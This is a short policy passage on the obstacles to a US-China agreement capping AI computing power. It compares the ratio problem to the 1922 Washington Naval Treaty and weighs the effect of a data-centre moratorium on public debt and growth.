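A limit on compute would lead to a dispute about ratios. American companies have nearly eight times as much computing power as Chinese ones, so an equal limit at China's present level would make them give up nearly seven-eighths of theirs and require no cuts from China. A limit in proportion to what each country has would make the American lead permanent. Naval powers had the same problem in 1922, when the Washington Naval Treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain and to the United States. The treaty held for more than a decade, but Japan resented the ratio and eventually withdrew.

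Public debt gives Washington another reason to avoid the strongest agreements. A moratorium would reduce borrowing for data centres, but this borrowing probably adds little to interest rates, and the slower growth that usually follows an investment boom would do more harm to the federal budget. China would lose less growth, because AI investment is a smaller part of its economy, but its cities would own even more data centres without customers.
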